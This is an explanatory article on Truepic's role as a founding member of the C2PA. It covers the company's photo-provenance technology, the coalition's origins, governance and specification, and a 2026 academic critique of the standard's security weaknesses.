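# Truepic's role as a founding member of the C2PA

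## What is content provenance, and what had Truepic built before the C2PA?

Content provenance is the record of what device or program made a photo, video, audio file or document, when and where it was made, and how it has been edited since. Truepic, a software company in San Diego, has sold tools for proving the origin of photos since 2017. In February 2021 it joined Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel and Microsoft in founding the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which publishes a common technical standard for such records. By then Truepic had built two generations of its own system and had put the second inside a prototype phone.

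Most photos already carry some provenance. A phone writes the time, the place and the camera model into the file as metadata, usually in a format called Exif. Anyone can edit these entries because no cryptographic signature protects them, according to the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026). An unedited photo can also mislead. Gizmodo listed examples in 2020, such as real dolphins wrongly said to be in a Venice canal and real firefighters wrongly said to be in California.

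One response is forensics, which examines a finished picture for traces of editing or generation. Sherif Hanna, then a vice president at Truepic, argued against relying on it in an interview with Wharton's Mack Institute. He said that detection would get harder as AI got better at forgery, and that a false date or location leaves no trace in the pixels. He wanted to prove what is real instead. Truepic sells that alternative, so the argument is self-interested, but the point about dates and places is hard to dispute because a detector has nothing to find in a miscaptioned photo.

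Detection also does little to help when people refuse to believe real pictures. In Digital Trends' *How a blockchain-based digital photo notary is fighting fraud and fake news*, Mounir Ibrahim, a former US diplomat in Syria who joined Truepic in 2018, said that members of the UN Security Council dismissed photos of atrocities because nobody could prove they were authentic.

Still, signed provenance exists only where somebody chose to add it, and most pictures have only editable metadata. The MIT textbook outline *Image Forensics and Authentication* therefore treats signed provenance and forensics as complementary. Truepic did the same in practice when it bought Fourandsix, a photo-forensics company, and announced that the forensics researcher Hany Farid would help it develop fraud detection for pre-existing photos. In *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions* (2026), Ibrahim,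 now Truepic's head of public affairs, concedes that authentication is no "silver bullet".

The idea of a camera that authenticates its own pictures is much older than Truepic. NASA's *Digital Camera with Apparatus for Authentication of Images* (1993) is a patent application for such a camera. In 2013, the human rights group WITNESS and the developers of the Guardian Project released InformaCam, a phone app that signed photos and videos and gathered metadata.

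### Hashes, signatures and certificates

These systems all use the same few cryptographic tools. One is the *hash*, a short value that a fixed procedure computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and a good procedure makes it practically impossible to find a different file with the same hash.

A toy hash for a picture of four grey pixels could multiply the first pixel's brightness by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3 and the fourth by 4, add the results, and keep the remainder after dividing by 33. If the brightness values are 120, 64, 200 and 15, the sum is 908 and the hash is 17. Brightening the third pixel by one step, from 200 to 201, changes the sum to 911 and the hash to 20.

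A *digital signature* ties the hash to whoever holds a secret number, the private key. A matching public key lets everyone else check the result. In a miniature version of the RSA signature scheme, let the private key be 7 and the public key 3, both used with the same divisor, 33:

- The signer raises the hash to the 7th power and keeps the remainder: 17⁷ leaves 8. The signature is 8, and it travels with the picture.
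- The recipient cubes the signature, 8³ = 512, which leaves 17, and separately computes the hash of the picture. Both are 17, so the signature holds.
- If someone has changed the third pixel, the recipient's hash is 20 while the signature still yields 17. The check fails. To repair it the forger would need a signature for 20, and making one takes the private key.

With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private key, and many pictures share each hash. Real systems use far larger keys and hashes. Truepic chose SHA-256, which produces 256-bit hashes. A failed check shows only that the bytes have changed, not whether a forger edited the picture or a website routinely compressed it.

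A *certificate* identifies who holds the private key, which a successful signature check alone does not reveal. It is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a named product or organisation. The documentation for a later Truepic product shows that a certificate typically includes the issuer, the company that owns the app, and its validity dates. A *certificate authority* (CA) issues certificates and signs them with its own key. The recipient therefore checks the CA's signature on the certificate, then the certified key's signature on the photo, and has to trust the CA for either check to count. Young and colleagues stress that even valid provenance does not prove the content is true. It shows who signed the content, and people still have to judge how far to believe the signer.

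### Truepic's founding and first customers

Craig Stack, Truepic's founder, traced the idea partly to his wife's matchmaking service, where applicants often did not look like their photos. He told this story in Xconomy's *Fake Photo Blocker*, a report on the app's launch in 2017, along with others about fake Super Bowl tickets and misrepresented holiday rentals. Jeff McGregor, a web entrepreneur, had joined as chief executive the previous autumn, and investors had put in $1.75 million.

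Sources disagree on when Truepic was founded. A company press release (Truepic, 2018) gives 2016, as does Qualcomm (2024). But Truepic's first patent, *Systems and methods for authenticating photographic image data* (Stack, Lyons and Lyons, 2016), dates back to an application filed on 3 August 2015 and lists Truepic LLC of La Jolla, California, as the applicant. Truepic's statement to a US Senate forum, *Written Statement by Mounir Ibrahim* (Ibrahim, 2023), also dates its work to 2015. Probably the invention and some legal entity existed in 2015 and the business itself began in 2016. Xconomy named only Stack as a founder, while Truepic's *About us* page now calls Jason Lyons, one of his co-inventors, a co-founder.

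Insurance was the commercial target from the start, since insurers pay claims on the strength of photos and lose money to fake ones. Truepic gave consumers a free app and charged businesses a subscription. McGregor listed other early uses in Kaptur's *10 questions for a founder*, among them property management, dating profiles and employees who clock in with a selfie. The customers that Truepic named in June 2018, when it raised another $8 million and had 16 full-time staff, were a mixed group:

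- the moderators of Reddit's "Ask Me Anything" interviews, who used it to verify guests
- the Syrian American Medical Society, which documented conditions inside Syria
- the Antiquities Coalition, which recorded threatened heritage sites in Nubia
- Kopari Beauty, which wanted credible before-and-after pictures.

The company also claimed use in more than 100 countries, without saying how much use.

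### How Controlled Capture works

Truepic calls its method Controlled Capture. The company's software takes the picture itself and accepts no existing files, so no one could have tampered with the picture before the software received it.

In the first generation, the user opened Truepic's app, or a client's app with Truepic's camera built in, and took a photo. The app computed a SHA-256 hash of the image and the sensor readings and uploaded everything to Truepic's servers. The servers added their own time, because a user can reset a phone's clock. Stack and colleagues had also patented a time limit, which required the photo to reach the server within a set period after the user opened the app. The system checked the location by comparing GPS with nearby Wi-Fi signals and barometric pressure. Truepic says on its technology page that there are more than 20 such tests. The servers then stored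 the original with a report on the results and wrote its hash to the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can rewrite. McGregor told Digital Trends that the sequence took about 12 seconds.

One of those tests dealt with a fraud that cryptography cannot detect. McGregor told Digital Trends that some early users pointed the app at an existing picture. A claimant could find a picture of a dented Honda online, photograph the screen, and get a new image with a genuine time and place and valid signatures. Truepic's software therefore tries to detect whether the camera faced a flat surface or a real scene. McGregor claimed a high degree of accuracy but gave no error rate.

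The second generation, Controlled Capture 2.0, dropped both the blockchain and the compulsory upload. Truepic describes the process in this order:

1. Software inside the camera app generates a private and a public key. The private key never leaves the phone, and the public key goes to Truepic's certificate authority.
2. The certificate authority checks the integrity of the phone and issues a certificate for the key.
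3. When the user takes a picture, the software collects the pixels along with the location, a depth map and other sensor data, and checks them.
4. It writes the image and this metadata into one file.
5. It signs the contents with the private key, adds a trusted time stamp and embeds the signature in the file.

The proof was now attached to the photo instead of being stored on Truepic's servers. It also depended more on the phone, because the signing software signs whatever data it receives, whether or not that data is genuine.

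### The 2020 prototype phone

WITNESS's *Ticks or it didn't happen* (2019), a survey of capture tools that included Truepic's, warned that an attacker could slip fake content into the brief gap between a phone's operating system and an app. An ordinary app cannot fully close that gap, because the operating system controls the camera.

Truepic responded by moving the work into the phone's chip. On 15 October 2020, according to a press release reprinted in Android Police's *This new technology may restore trust in photos and videos* (2020), it announced a prototype phone built with Qualcomm, whose Snapdragon processors run many Android handsets. The system, named Foresight, ran on the reference design for the Snapdragon 865. In its original announcement, Truepic listed four components: a trusted application in the chip's protected execution environment, connecting software for Android, a certificate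 authority in the cloud, and a modified version of the phone's own camera app. The user chose a "Secure" mode in the same way as portrait mode. Image data then passed through protected hardware, isolated from the operating system, and the phone sealed the pixels, date, time, location and depth map into the file.

A public demonstration followed within weeks. The photojournalist Sara Naomi Lewkowicz took pictures around New York with the prototype and edited them in a special version of Photoshop that kept the record intact. The Content Authenticity Initiative, Adobe's project for promoting provenance, published them in *Secure Mode Enabled* and called them the first images ever captured with its form of attribution. One file name includes the date 15 November 2020.

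Truepic described the phone as the world's first native integration of hardware-secured photo capture, and the C2PA's founding press release (2021) made the same claim. The press release is weaker support than it appears because Truepic was one of the six members announcing the coalition. The prototype itself is well documented, however, since Qualcomm publicly endorsed it and reporters interviewed both companies.

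Truepic's technology took longer than planned to reach the public. Solon (2020), in *Qualcomm announces revolutionary photo and video verification tool*, reported Hanna's forecast that phones with it would arrive in 2021, while Cipriani, in TIME's list of the year's best inventions, expected them in spring 2022. Truepic depended on other companies to get the technology into phones. Android Central's *Fake photos and videos are a huge problem* observed that Truepic could not force a manufacturer to include it in a camera app, and that Apple makes its own chips. In October 2023, Qualcomm announced built-in support in a newer processor, the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3, according to Axios' *The fight against deepfakes expands to hardware* (2023).

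Sam Gregory of WITNESS told Solon that if such tools became common but not universal, people might treat a photo without the mark as false. WITNESS had already pointed out that people with old phones or poor connections would lose out, as would those for whom having a verification app on their phone is itself a risk.

### Why Truepic wanted a shared standard

With the first generation, a recipient who doubted a photo had to look it up on Truepic's website using a code printed on the image. Version 2.0 put the proof in the file, but in a private format, so a newspaper's picture desk would have needed Truepic's tools to read it and another set of tools for each competitor's format.

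Truepic itself has said something close to this. Hanna told the Mack Institute that if the technology "remains completely proprietary, it won't scale", and described a future coalition of sensor makers, chip makers, browsers and app developers. Truepic wrote on its technology page that the software people use to view photos should be able to authenticate them. Ibrahim later made a related argument about watermarks, which are hidden marks that only the right decoder can read. Other platforms can't detect the mark if the decoder is private, but publishing the decoder lets forgers add or remove the mark.

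Truepic's commercial reasons for supporting an open format are inferred. Truepic sells signing, and a signature is worth more when more programs can check it. The company could still charge for products that used an open format. Solon reported that phone makers would pay Truepic to switch on the secure mode, and Qualcomm describes Truepic's later product as an "enterprise-grade version" of the open specification. So small a company would also probably have struggled to persuade Adobe or the browser makers to support a format that it alone controlled.

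Truepic had begun working on provenance standards before the C2PA existed. When the Content Authenticity Initiative published its white paper in August 2020, WITNESS's *Launch of the Content Authenticity Initiative White Paper* (2020) listed Truepic, Microsoft and the BBC in the working group that was developing the initiative's standards. These three and Adobe, which led the initiative, later became four of the C2PA's six founders.

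## How was the C2PA founded, and how does it relate to the Content Authenticity Initiative and Project Origin?

The C2PA took over the standards work of two older groups: the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI), which Adobe led, and Project Origin, which Microsoft and the BBC led. Both groups continued as promoters of the standard. Truepic founded neither group. It came to the C2PA through the CAI, where a Truepic vice president had co-written the technical white paper.

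### The Content Authenticity Initiative

Adobe, The New York Times and Twitter announced the CAI on 4 November 2019. They wanted a reliable way for creators to attach their names to their work, and for viewers to see how much it had been altered. Adobe's *Introducing the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2019) gives the goal as "an industry standard for digital content attribution". An Adobe team would outline the design, and other companies would help shape it. When Adobe previewed its attribution tool in Photoshop a year later, it also told artists that getting credit for their pictures could bring them more work (*The Content Authenticity Initiative unveils content attribution tool within Photoshop and Behance*, 2020).

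The CAI published its design in a white paper in August 2020. Andy Parsons, who runs the initiative at Adobe, summarised the two main building blocks in *CAI Achieves Milestone*. An *assertion* records who made or changed a file and how, for example that a photographer cropped it. A *claim* adds the cryptographic protection that lets others check the assertions. The records could be embedded in the file or stored in the cloud and linked to it.

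A photographer in danger could also remove the location without affecting the rest of the record. WITNESS, which co-wrote the paper, welcomed this but noted that nobody had yet decided who would govern the list of trusted signers. The CAI began with still images and left video for 2021.

### Project Origin

Project Origin dealt with news, mainly video. Viewers often see news clips on social media instead of the broadcaster's own site, and a forger can copy the broadcaster's logo and studio set. The project's founders wanted viewers to be able to check that a clip came from the named publisher and that nobody had tampered with it on the way.

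*What can we do?* (2021), by Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, traces the company's involvement to the World Economic Forum in Davos in early 2019. The director of a news organisation watched several deepfakes with Horvitz there and asked the question that became the title. Horvitz then put together a team at Microsoft Research to design a system called Authentication of Media via Provenance (AMP). The BBC and the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada already had a joint project, and The New York Times was studying how readers respond to information about a photo's origin. The groups learned of each other largely through events organised by the Partnership on AI, including one in London in May 2019.

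Horvitz wrote that the four organisations set up Project Origin in 2020, but Fisher (2025), in *Preserving Media Provenance Metadata with C2PA*, gives 2019, possibly counting from the London meeting.

England, Malvar and colleagues (2020), in *AMP*, explained why signing a streamed video is harder than signing a photo. A single hash of the whole file would force the viewer to download everything before the player could check any of it. Streaming services also switch between versions of different quality as the connection speeds up or slows down, and each version has different bytes. AMP therefore works in pieces:

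1. The publisher's software divides the video into chunks of perhaps a few seconds and computes a hash of each.
2. It lists the hashes in order in a signed record, which England and colleagues call a *manifest*.
3. It stores the manifest in a database and registers it in a ledger that a group of media organisations governs.
4. The viewer's player fetches the manifest, hashes each chunk as it arrives and compares the results.

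If each chunk lasts four seconds, a two-minute clip has 30 hashes, and the player can check the first four seconds without waiting for the rest. Offering the clip at three quality levels would require 90 hashes. A company that re-encodes the video can sign a new manifest that points to the original. If it doesn't, a watermark in the video can still lead the player to the original manifest, though the hashes will no longer match.

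This chain started when the publisher released the video, so viewers had to rely on the publisher's own checks for everything earlier. In *Multi-Stakeholder Media Provenance Management to Counter Synthetic Media Risks in News Publishing*, a 2020 conference paper, Aythora, Burke-Agüero and other members of the project noted that Adobe and others were working on the part from camera to newsroom, and that talks about one open standard for the whole route were under way. The groups already had people in common. Jatin Aythora of the BBC, Paul England of Microsoft, Bruce MacCormack of CBC/Radio-Canada and Marc Lavallee of The New York Times co-wrote both this paper and the CAI's white paper.

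### Truepic's work with the CAI before 2021

Truepic was working with the CAI by August 2020. Sherif Hanna of Truepic is one of the white paper's eleven authors, and his colleague Thomas Zeng is listed as a contributor. Hany Farid, whom Truepic had earlier brought in to work on fraud detection, is also an author, listed under the University of California, Berkeley. It is unclear from the list of names who wrote which part. In October 2020, Adobe named Truepic among the companies that had shared technical work with the initiative.

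The date Truepic formally joined the CAI is undocumented. The CAI only began inviting applications that December, so the safest description of Truepic is "collaborator", the CAI's own word for it at the time. Truepic was not a founder of Project Origin, and the 2020 Origin paper has no Truepic authors.

The collaboration also led to a public demonstration. At an online event on 8 December 2020, the CAI presented photos that Sara Naomi Lewkowicz took with the Truepic and Qualcomm prototype phone. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Restoring Trust in the Age of (Dis)Information* (2020) describes this as the first practical, end-to-end use of the CAI's standard. When Truepic announced the phone that October, it said the provenance data followed "emerging open standards". It probably meant the CAI's draft, since the CAI called the phone the first secure hardware implementation of its standard.

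### The founding of the C2PA

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic announced the C2PA on 22 February 2021. Work had probably begun around January, since Adobe's *Announcing the C2PA Draft Specification* (2021), published at the start of September, says the draft took eight months.

Legally, the coalition is a project of the Joint Development Foundation, a Linux Foundation affiliate that gives companies a ready-made framework for writing standards together. According to the founding release, the C2PA would write specifications for images, video, audio and documents that define what information belongs with each type of file, how software stores and presents it, and how a recipient can find evidence of tampering. The founders wanted the specifications to cover a file's whole path from the capturing device to the viewer, and any online platform to be able to adopt them.

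The C2PA would write one set of technical standards, while the CAI and Project Origin would "continue to pursue adoption, prototyping and education" in their own communities. For the CAI, that meant capture, editing tools and creative work, according to Arm's *New C2PA Standards Group to Fight Disinformation*; for Project Origin, it meant news publishing.

The coalition's six founders only partly overlapped with the founders of the two earlier groups. The New York Times had helped to found both groups but was not among the six. Twitter and CBC/Radio-Canada were not among them either, although both had joined by the time the C2PA (2022) released version 1.0 of its specification. Arm, Intel and Truepic had not helped to found either earlier group.

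Truepic was a very small company compared with the other founders, but two of the three recent advances cited in the release depended on its work. The three were Project Origin's system for news, Truepic's hardware-secured photo capture, and the CAI's end-to-end demonstration, which used the Truepic phone. The release also includes statements from Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft and Truepic, but none from Arm or Intel. Truepic was one of the issuers of the release, but the five other founders also put their names to it.

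In his statement of Truepic's reasons, chief executive Jeff McGregor called provenance the only workable long-term way to restore trust in online media, and said that industry-wide adoption through an open standard was "crucial to the long-term health of the internet". He expected the C2PA to make it easier to distribute trustworthy content at scale. He did not mention Truepic's commercial interest.

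An account from outside the six founders gives Truepic less prominence. *Interoperable Provenance Authentication of Broadcast Media using Open Standards-based Metadata* (Simmons and Winograd, 2024) describes the C2PA as a combination of Adobe's specification work, mostly on still images, and Microsoft's, almost entirely on video. It attributes the arrival of version 1.0 in less than a year to the progress those two companies had already made. Truepic appears in this history only as a founder and a member of the steering committee, which governs the coalition.

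Both accounts can be right. Truepic brought a working method of capture, and Adobe and Microsoft brought most of the earlier specification work. However, Simmons and Winograd's summary leaves out the CAI white paper, which Adobe calls "foundational" and Hanna helped write. Truepic therefore contributed to the earlier specification work, but how much is unknown.

### Three groups that people confuse

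Writing the standard has been the C2PA's job since February 2021. The most common mistake is to treat the CAI as the standards body. Adobe Research, for instance, describes the C2PA's standard as "established by the CAI". This is understandable because the CAI did set out to write a standard, and throughout 2020 it called its drafts "CAI standards". The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Reaching Major Milestones with 1,000-Members, Content Credentials in Adobe Firefly*, from 2023, describes the C2PA as working on the blueprint and the CAI as building a community to use it.

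Joining the CAI does not make anyone a member of the C2PA, which has taken its own applications from the start. The CAI is also much larger. Simmons and Winograd counted 120 companies in the C2PA in May 2024. The CAI's *5,000 members* (2025) reports that the initiative welcomed its 4,000th member late in 2024 and reached 5,000 about eight months later. Those members support the standard, but most have no role in writing it.

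The C2PA's formal founders were the BBC and five companies, including Truepic, Arm and Intel. Some people also describe Project Origin as a co-founder. According to Fisher's slides, Origin and the CAI "joined together" to create the C2PA, and Halford, in *Fighting misinformation*, a BBC post about Project Origin, refers to the C2PA as a group "which it helped form". This is partly right, since the leaders of both groups did set up the coalition. Horvitz was Project Origin's executive sponsor, and Dana Rao, who spoke for Adobe in the founding release, held the same position at the CAI. But in 2022 the C2PA itself referred to Origin and the CAI as "partner organisations". A history that names only those two as founders leaves out Truepic, Arm and Intel.

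### The three groups up to 2026

Adobe still runs the CAI. In September 2026 the CAI still reported more than 5,000 members, while its public directory, which includes only members who choose to appear, listed 1,053. It campaigns for adoption, advises policymakers and runs education programmes. It also publishes free, open-source software, which Adobe's staff largely write and maintain. One program, c2patool, lets developers read, sign and check Content Credentials, the public name for records that follow the C2PA specification. The CAI also offers a website for checking files. The free tools overlap with the signing services Truepic sells, but anyone who signs with the free tools still needs a certificate that other people's software will accept.

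Part of the CAI's original purpose has since moved out of the C2PA. As Fisher explains, version 2.0 of the specification, from January 2024, concentrates on the hardware and software that made a file and no longer covers the people and organisations behind it. The separate Creator Assertions Working Group took over attaching creators' names. Adobe led the group at first, and the group joined the Decentralized Identity Foundation in March 2025. In October 2026, its chairs announced plans to make it a Joint Development Foundation project, separate from the C2PA but aligned with it.

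Project Origin has changed more than the CAI. According to Fisher, it was only a collaboration agreement between a few organisations, with no structure for taking on hundreds of newsrooms. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body that news organisations have funded since 1965, joined Project Origin's steering committee in March 2023. By then, Origin aimed to make the C2PA's specification "realistic and relevant for newsrooms around the world" (IPTC, 2023).

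The IPTC "adopted" Project Origin in 2024, and a new Media Provenance Committee now continues the project's work under Bruce MacCormack, who co-wrote the 2020 Origin paper. BBC staff lead two of the committee's three working groups, on governance and education, and the third helps newsrooms use the technology. The Origin name is still used for a list of verified news publishers. According to the IPTC, Truepic, which had no part in founding Project Origin, supplied the certificates for the list's first trial, in which the BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada took part.

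## What does the C2PA specification define, and what part of it can be traced to Truepic?

The C2PA specification defines the *manifest*, a signed record of where a file came from and how it has changed, and explains how software should attach and check manifests. Truepic has helped govern the specification from the beginning and was still on the steering committee in November 2026. Its share of the writing is much harder to establish because the C2PA publishes the text as joint work.

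### What a manifest contains

A manifest starts with *assertions*, the same kind of statements about a file's origin and edits as in the CAI's white paper. According to the C2PA's explainer, companies can add their own assertions to the standard set. Every standard manifest needs at least one assertion about actions, which records whether the software created the file or opened an existing one for editing. For a video from a generative AI model, the C2PA's implementation guidance lists the action as "created" and uses a further field to identify the source as a trained algorithm.

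Another assertion contains a hash of the file's content. The C2PA calls this a *hard binding* because it ties the manifest to one exact file. The software then hashes each assertion, lists the results in a *claim*, and signs the claim. *Identity Assertion* (2024), a companion specification for adding people's names, explains that the signature comes from the vendor of the camera or program, not the photographer.

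The toy photo from the first section had a hash of 17, and changing one pixel made it 20. In a C2PA file, one assertion would contain the original hash, 17.

- A forger who changes the pixel gets a picture with a hash of 20, which doesn't match the 17 in the assertion.
- If the forger also changes the 17 to 20, the assertion itself has a new hash, which doesn't match the one in the claim.
- If the forger corrects the claim too, the signature fails, and making a new one takes the private key.

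The hard binding can't cover every byte of the file. The manifest usually sits inside the file, and a hash can't include itself, so the software has to skip at least that part. The specification also lets it skip other parts, such as ordinary metadata. The skipped parts are called *exclusion ranges*, and they matter a great deal to the specification's critics.

When a program makes a file out of existing ones, it lists them as *ingredients* and includes their manifests. A collage of three signed photos would have four manifests, one for each photo and one for the collage.

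Anyone can delete a manifest. As a backup, the specification allows a *soft binding*, which is either an invisible watermark or a fingerprint computed from the picture. Software can use it to find a copy of the manifest online.

Little of the underlying technology is new. The C2PA (2025) says it preferred established standards, such as the X.509 certificate format, to make adoption easier.

### A photo from Truepic's camera to Photoshop

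Mallory Lindahl, an intern at Truepic, tried the system across two companies' products. She took a photo at Picklesburgh, a pickle festival in Pittsburgh, with Lens, which Truepic sells to app makers for capturing signed pictures. She then opened the photo in Adobe Photoshop, switched on Content Credentials and edited the scene to look like a protest. She used Photoshop's generative AI to remove a giant pickle, fill in the skyline and add signs and flags to the crowd, then finished with blurring and colour matching. The whole job took less than an hour.

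Lindahl shows what viewing tools displayed, not the raw manifests, and Photoshop's feature was still in beta. Under the specification's current rules, the manifest from Lens would contain:

- an action stating that the software created the file, with a camera as the source
- the date, time and location
- a hash of the photo
- a claim listing the hashes of these assertions, and a signature from the capture software.

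Photoshop's manifest would contain:

- an action stating that Photoshop opened an existing picture
- the later edits, with the AI edits marked as such
- the original photo as an ingredient, along with its Lens manifest and the result of Photoshop's check on it
- a hash of the finished picture
- a new claim, with Adobe's signature.

Lindahl checked the result in Truepic's Display software and in the CAI's Verify tool. Both showed the date, time and place of the original. Display also listed the modifications and included the original image, while Verify showed that AI tools had been used. The demonstration is promotional, but it shows an Adobe program adding to a Truepic record that both companies' tools could then read.

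The finished file doesn't usually include the full original photo, so a verifier can't compare that photo with the hash in the Lens manifest. The viewer has to trust Photoshop's record that the two matched when Lindahl opened the file.

Lindahl did not test tampering. She did make a version without credentials, but that only shows what people see when there is nothing to check. What a verifier would report depends on how the file changed:

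- Suppose someone repaints a protest sign in a program that keeps the manifest but doesn't sign the new version. The hashes no longer match, so the verifier reports that the file has changed since Photoshop signed it, but not how.
- If the program deletes the manifest, the verifier finds no credentials. The picture looks like any other unsigned one unless a soft binding leads back to the record.
- If someone then opens the repainted picture in a program that supports the standard and saves it, the file gets a new, valid signature. The C2PA says that the new signer "implicitly attests" to the unrecorded change. If the old manifest is still there, the program should also record that it failed the check on opening.

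The third case is the most awkward because a viewer who sees only that the latest signature is valid could miss the gap in the history.

### Versions of the specification

The C2PA has revised the specification often, and the pace picked up in 2026:

- **Draft, 1 September 2021.** The C2PA invited public comments.
- **1.0, 21 December 2021.** The announcement followed in January. C2PA's *News* page lists it under 6 January 2022, although the text itself has the date 26 January.
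- **2.0, January 2024.** This was the version that left people and organisations to extensions.
- **2.1, 20 September 2024.** The date is on the cover of C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2024).
- **2.2, May 2025.** Leonard Rosenthol (2025) of Adobe announced it to a web standards group, and drew attention to a completely rewritten explainer.
- **2.3, 5 January 2026.** The C2PA (2026) announced it on 9 February. It added live video, plain text and more audio and video formats, along with more detailed editing histories and changes to how software detects tampering.
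- **2.4, April 2026.**
- **2.5, 9 October 2026.** This was the current version in early December 2026.

### How the coalition is governed

The C2PA has three levels of membership. Steering Members sit on the committee that governs the coalition and can join all the working groups, which draft the documents. General Members can join every working group but not the committee. Contributors can join only the groups that the committee opens to them, and they cannot cast formal votes. These rules come from the project charter, which the Joint Development Foundation provides as part of the membership agreement. A later version, the Joint Development Foundation's *Background and Membership Agreement Package Instructions* (2025), survives in a copy on an unofficial website. It lists a yearly fee of $35,000 for Steering Members and $5,000 for General Members, and no fee for Contributors.

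A new version of the specification begins as a draft in the Technical Working Group. Once the group approves the draft, it goes to the steering committee, which makes the final decision. The 2025 charter requires at least 30 days between the two approvals.

Both bodies try to decide by consensus, which the 2025 charter defines as general agreement without sustained opposition. If that fails, a decision needs 75% of the active voting members. Each company has one vote however many people it sends, so Truepic's vote counts as much as Google's. Truepic has never been able to block a version of the specification alone. When all six founders were active, a decision needed five votes, so any two could block it. With eleven active members, a decision needs nine votes, and blocking it takes three.

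A steering seat therefore mainly gives a member a say in what the C2PA approves and which working groups it sets up. Members don't need a seat to take part in drafting, since 37 General Members, including Qualcomm and WITNESS, could also join the working groups in November 2026. When TikTok moved up from General Member in July 2026, the C2PA (2026) said TikTok would help guide technical development, but a General Member could already do much of that.

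Under the earlier charter, participants in the Technical Working Group also had to license any patents essential to the specification without royalties, unless they gave notice beforehand that they were excluding them. This rule could have affected Truepic, which had patented parts of Controlled Capture, but it is unclear whether any of those patents are essential to the specification.

### Truepic's documented part

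Truepic's place on the steering committee is the best-documented part of its role. The earlier charter lists it as one of the six initial members. The March 2022 announcement that Sony had joined, which CIO Influence reposted, lists it with the other founders. The C2PA listed it again when Google joined in February 2024, and again when Amazon joined that September (C2PA, 2024).

Truepic was still a steering member on 25 November 2026, when C2PA's *Membership* page listed eleven: Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Publicis Groupe, Sony, TikTok and Truepic. Arm had become a General Member and Intel a Contributor, so only four of the six founders remained at the steering level. Founders have no permanent right to a seat, because three-quarters of the other active members can vote to move a company down a level. Truepic's continued presence shows a lasting commitment, which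 is notable for a company so much smaller than the others, but readers can't infer from it how Truepic voted.

Truepic may have influenced the text partly through the CAI's white paper, since Truepic's Sherif Hanna was one of its eleven authors. The C2PA's first technical charter adopted the paper's terms "assertion" and "claim", and asked the working group to define how assertions "are grouped together into a claim". The word "manifest" had appeared in Microsoft's AMP design. Truepic's Controlled Capture 2.0 also put a signed record inside the photo, but so did the CAI's design, and it is impossible to tell from the resemblance who borrowed from whom.

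The other evidence concerns software that follows the specification. The C2PA's public test files, which developers use to check their programs, include samples from Truepic. These show that Truepic had a working implementation and shared its output. Truepic also claims, on an undated sales page, to have been the first company to support version 2.0, but the claim has no independent confirmation. Even if the claim is true, Truepic could have been quick to adopt a text that others wrote, although a seat on the committee would have given it an early look at the changes.

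Most of the people named in leading roles in the coalition's documents are from outside Truepic. The first chair was Andrew Jenks of Microsoft, and Clement Wolf held the position by July 2026. Rosenthol of Adobe announced version 2.2. None of these documents identifies a Truepic employee as a chair or editor, but none lists the working groups' members either, so Truepic staff may have held such roles. By September 2025, Hanna had moved to Google, where he co-wrote the announcement of Content Credentials for its Pixel phones.

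The C2PA does not publicly credit individual clauses to companies. Members also have difficulty claiming credit themselves, because both versions of the charter bar them from disclosing unpublished information from meetings or drafts without approval. It is reasonable to say that Truepic helped develop and approve the specification, but public evidence does not show that it designed any particular feature.

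### The April 2026 critique

The specification that Truepic helped approve has serious weaknesses, according to Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*. Most of the team work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one member works at the US National Security Agency. They studied versions 2.2 to 2.4 and found only two security promises in the text:

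- **Claim integrity:** verification software can detect tampering with the credentials.
- **Weak file integrity:** it can detect changes to the file, except in the exclusion ranges.

They argue that any such system should also meet three further goals:

- **Timestamp agreement:** the signing device and the verifier agree on the time.
- **Validator consistency:** programs that follow the same version and trust the same signers reach the same verdict.
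- **Strong file integrity:** verification software detects a change to any part of the file, including ordinary metadata.

Their conclusion is that C2PA achieves none of the five.

In their simplest demonstration, the team replaced the GPS location in a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro with a false one. The phone puts the location in an exclusion range so that people can remove it later for privacy. ProofMode Verify, a checking tool that has passed the C2PA's Conformance Program, reported no problem and displayed the false location. An attacker can do this without a private key. The team suggests protecting the whole file and using additional signatures when someone needs to remove information.

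Their broadest objection is that verification software doesn't have to check whether a certificate has been revoked, or cancelled by its issuer. After Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI image, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. More than six months later, according to Golaszewski and colleagues, Adobe's Inspect tool still showed the signature as valid, while another tool, Verifieddit, showed it as invalid. Neither indicated that the certificate had been revoked. The C2PA made the check optional to protect privacy, since asking an issuer about a certificate's status can reveal what someone is looking at. Golaszewski's team replies that downloading a list of revoked certificates would be more private, but the specification forbids this.

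They also replaced a photo's trusted time stamp, which is an outside service's record of when the signature existed. This was possible because nothing in the signed data refers to the time stamp. In another case, a file from an Arizona government pilot passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed it.

These examples don't fully support the verdict that C2PA meets none of its goals. The team accept that the cryptography is sound. If someone repainted a sign in Lindahl's picture without access to a usable signing key, the picture would still fail the hash check. But the Nikon case shows that forgers can obtain a valid signature, and the Pixel case shows that a tool can display a false location beside a valid signature. Both problems matter for photos used as evidence, because where a photo was taken is often as important as what it shows.

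The C2PA's explainer says that Content Credentials show whether the record of a file's history is well formed and free from tampering, whether it belongs to the file, and whether the signer is on a known trust list. They do not show whether the recorded history is true. The explainer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials, and adds that nobody should judge a file on that basis alone.

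Elsewhere the explainer goes further, saying that "any alteration to either the asset or the provenance, however insignificant" would break the match between the two, but changes within an exclusion range do not. It also says that a badge shows users that a file is "authentic and intact". The C2PA defines authenticity as a set of facts that software can verify as free from tampering, but many viewers will take "authentic" to mean that the picture shows what really happened. Golaszewski and colleagues use the word in roughly the second sense and complain that promotional material has overstated what the technology does.

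The C2PA's news page listed no reply to the paper as of 26 August 2026, although one may have appeared elsewhere. The team say that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro had already incorporated some of their suggestions, but they found that version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns. Version 2.5 came out six months after the paper, so their findings do not cover it.

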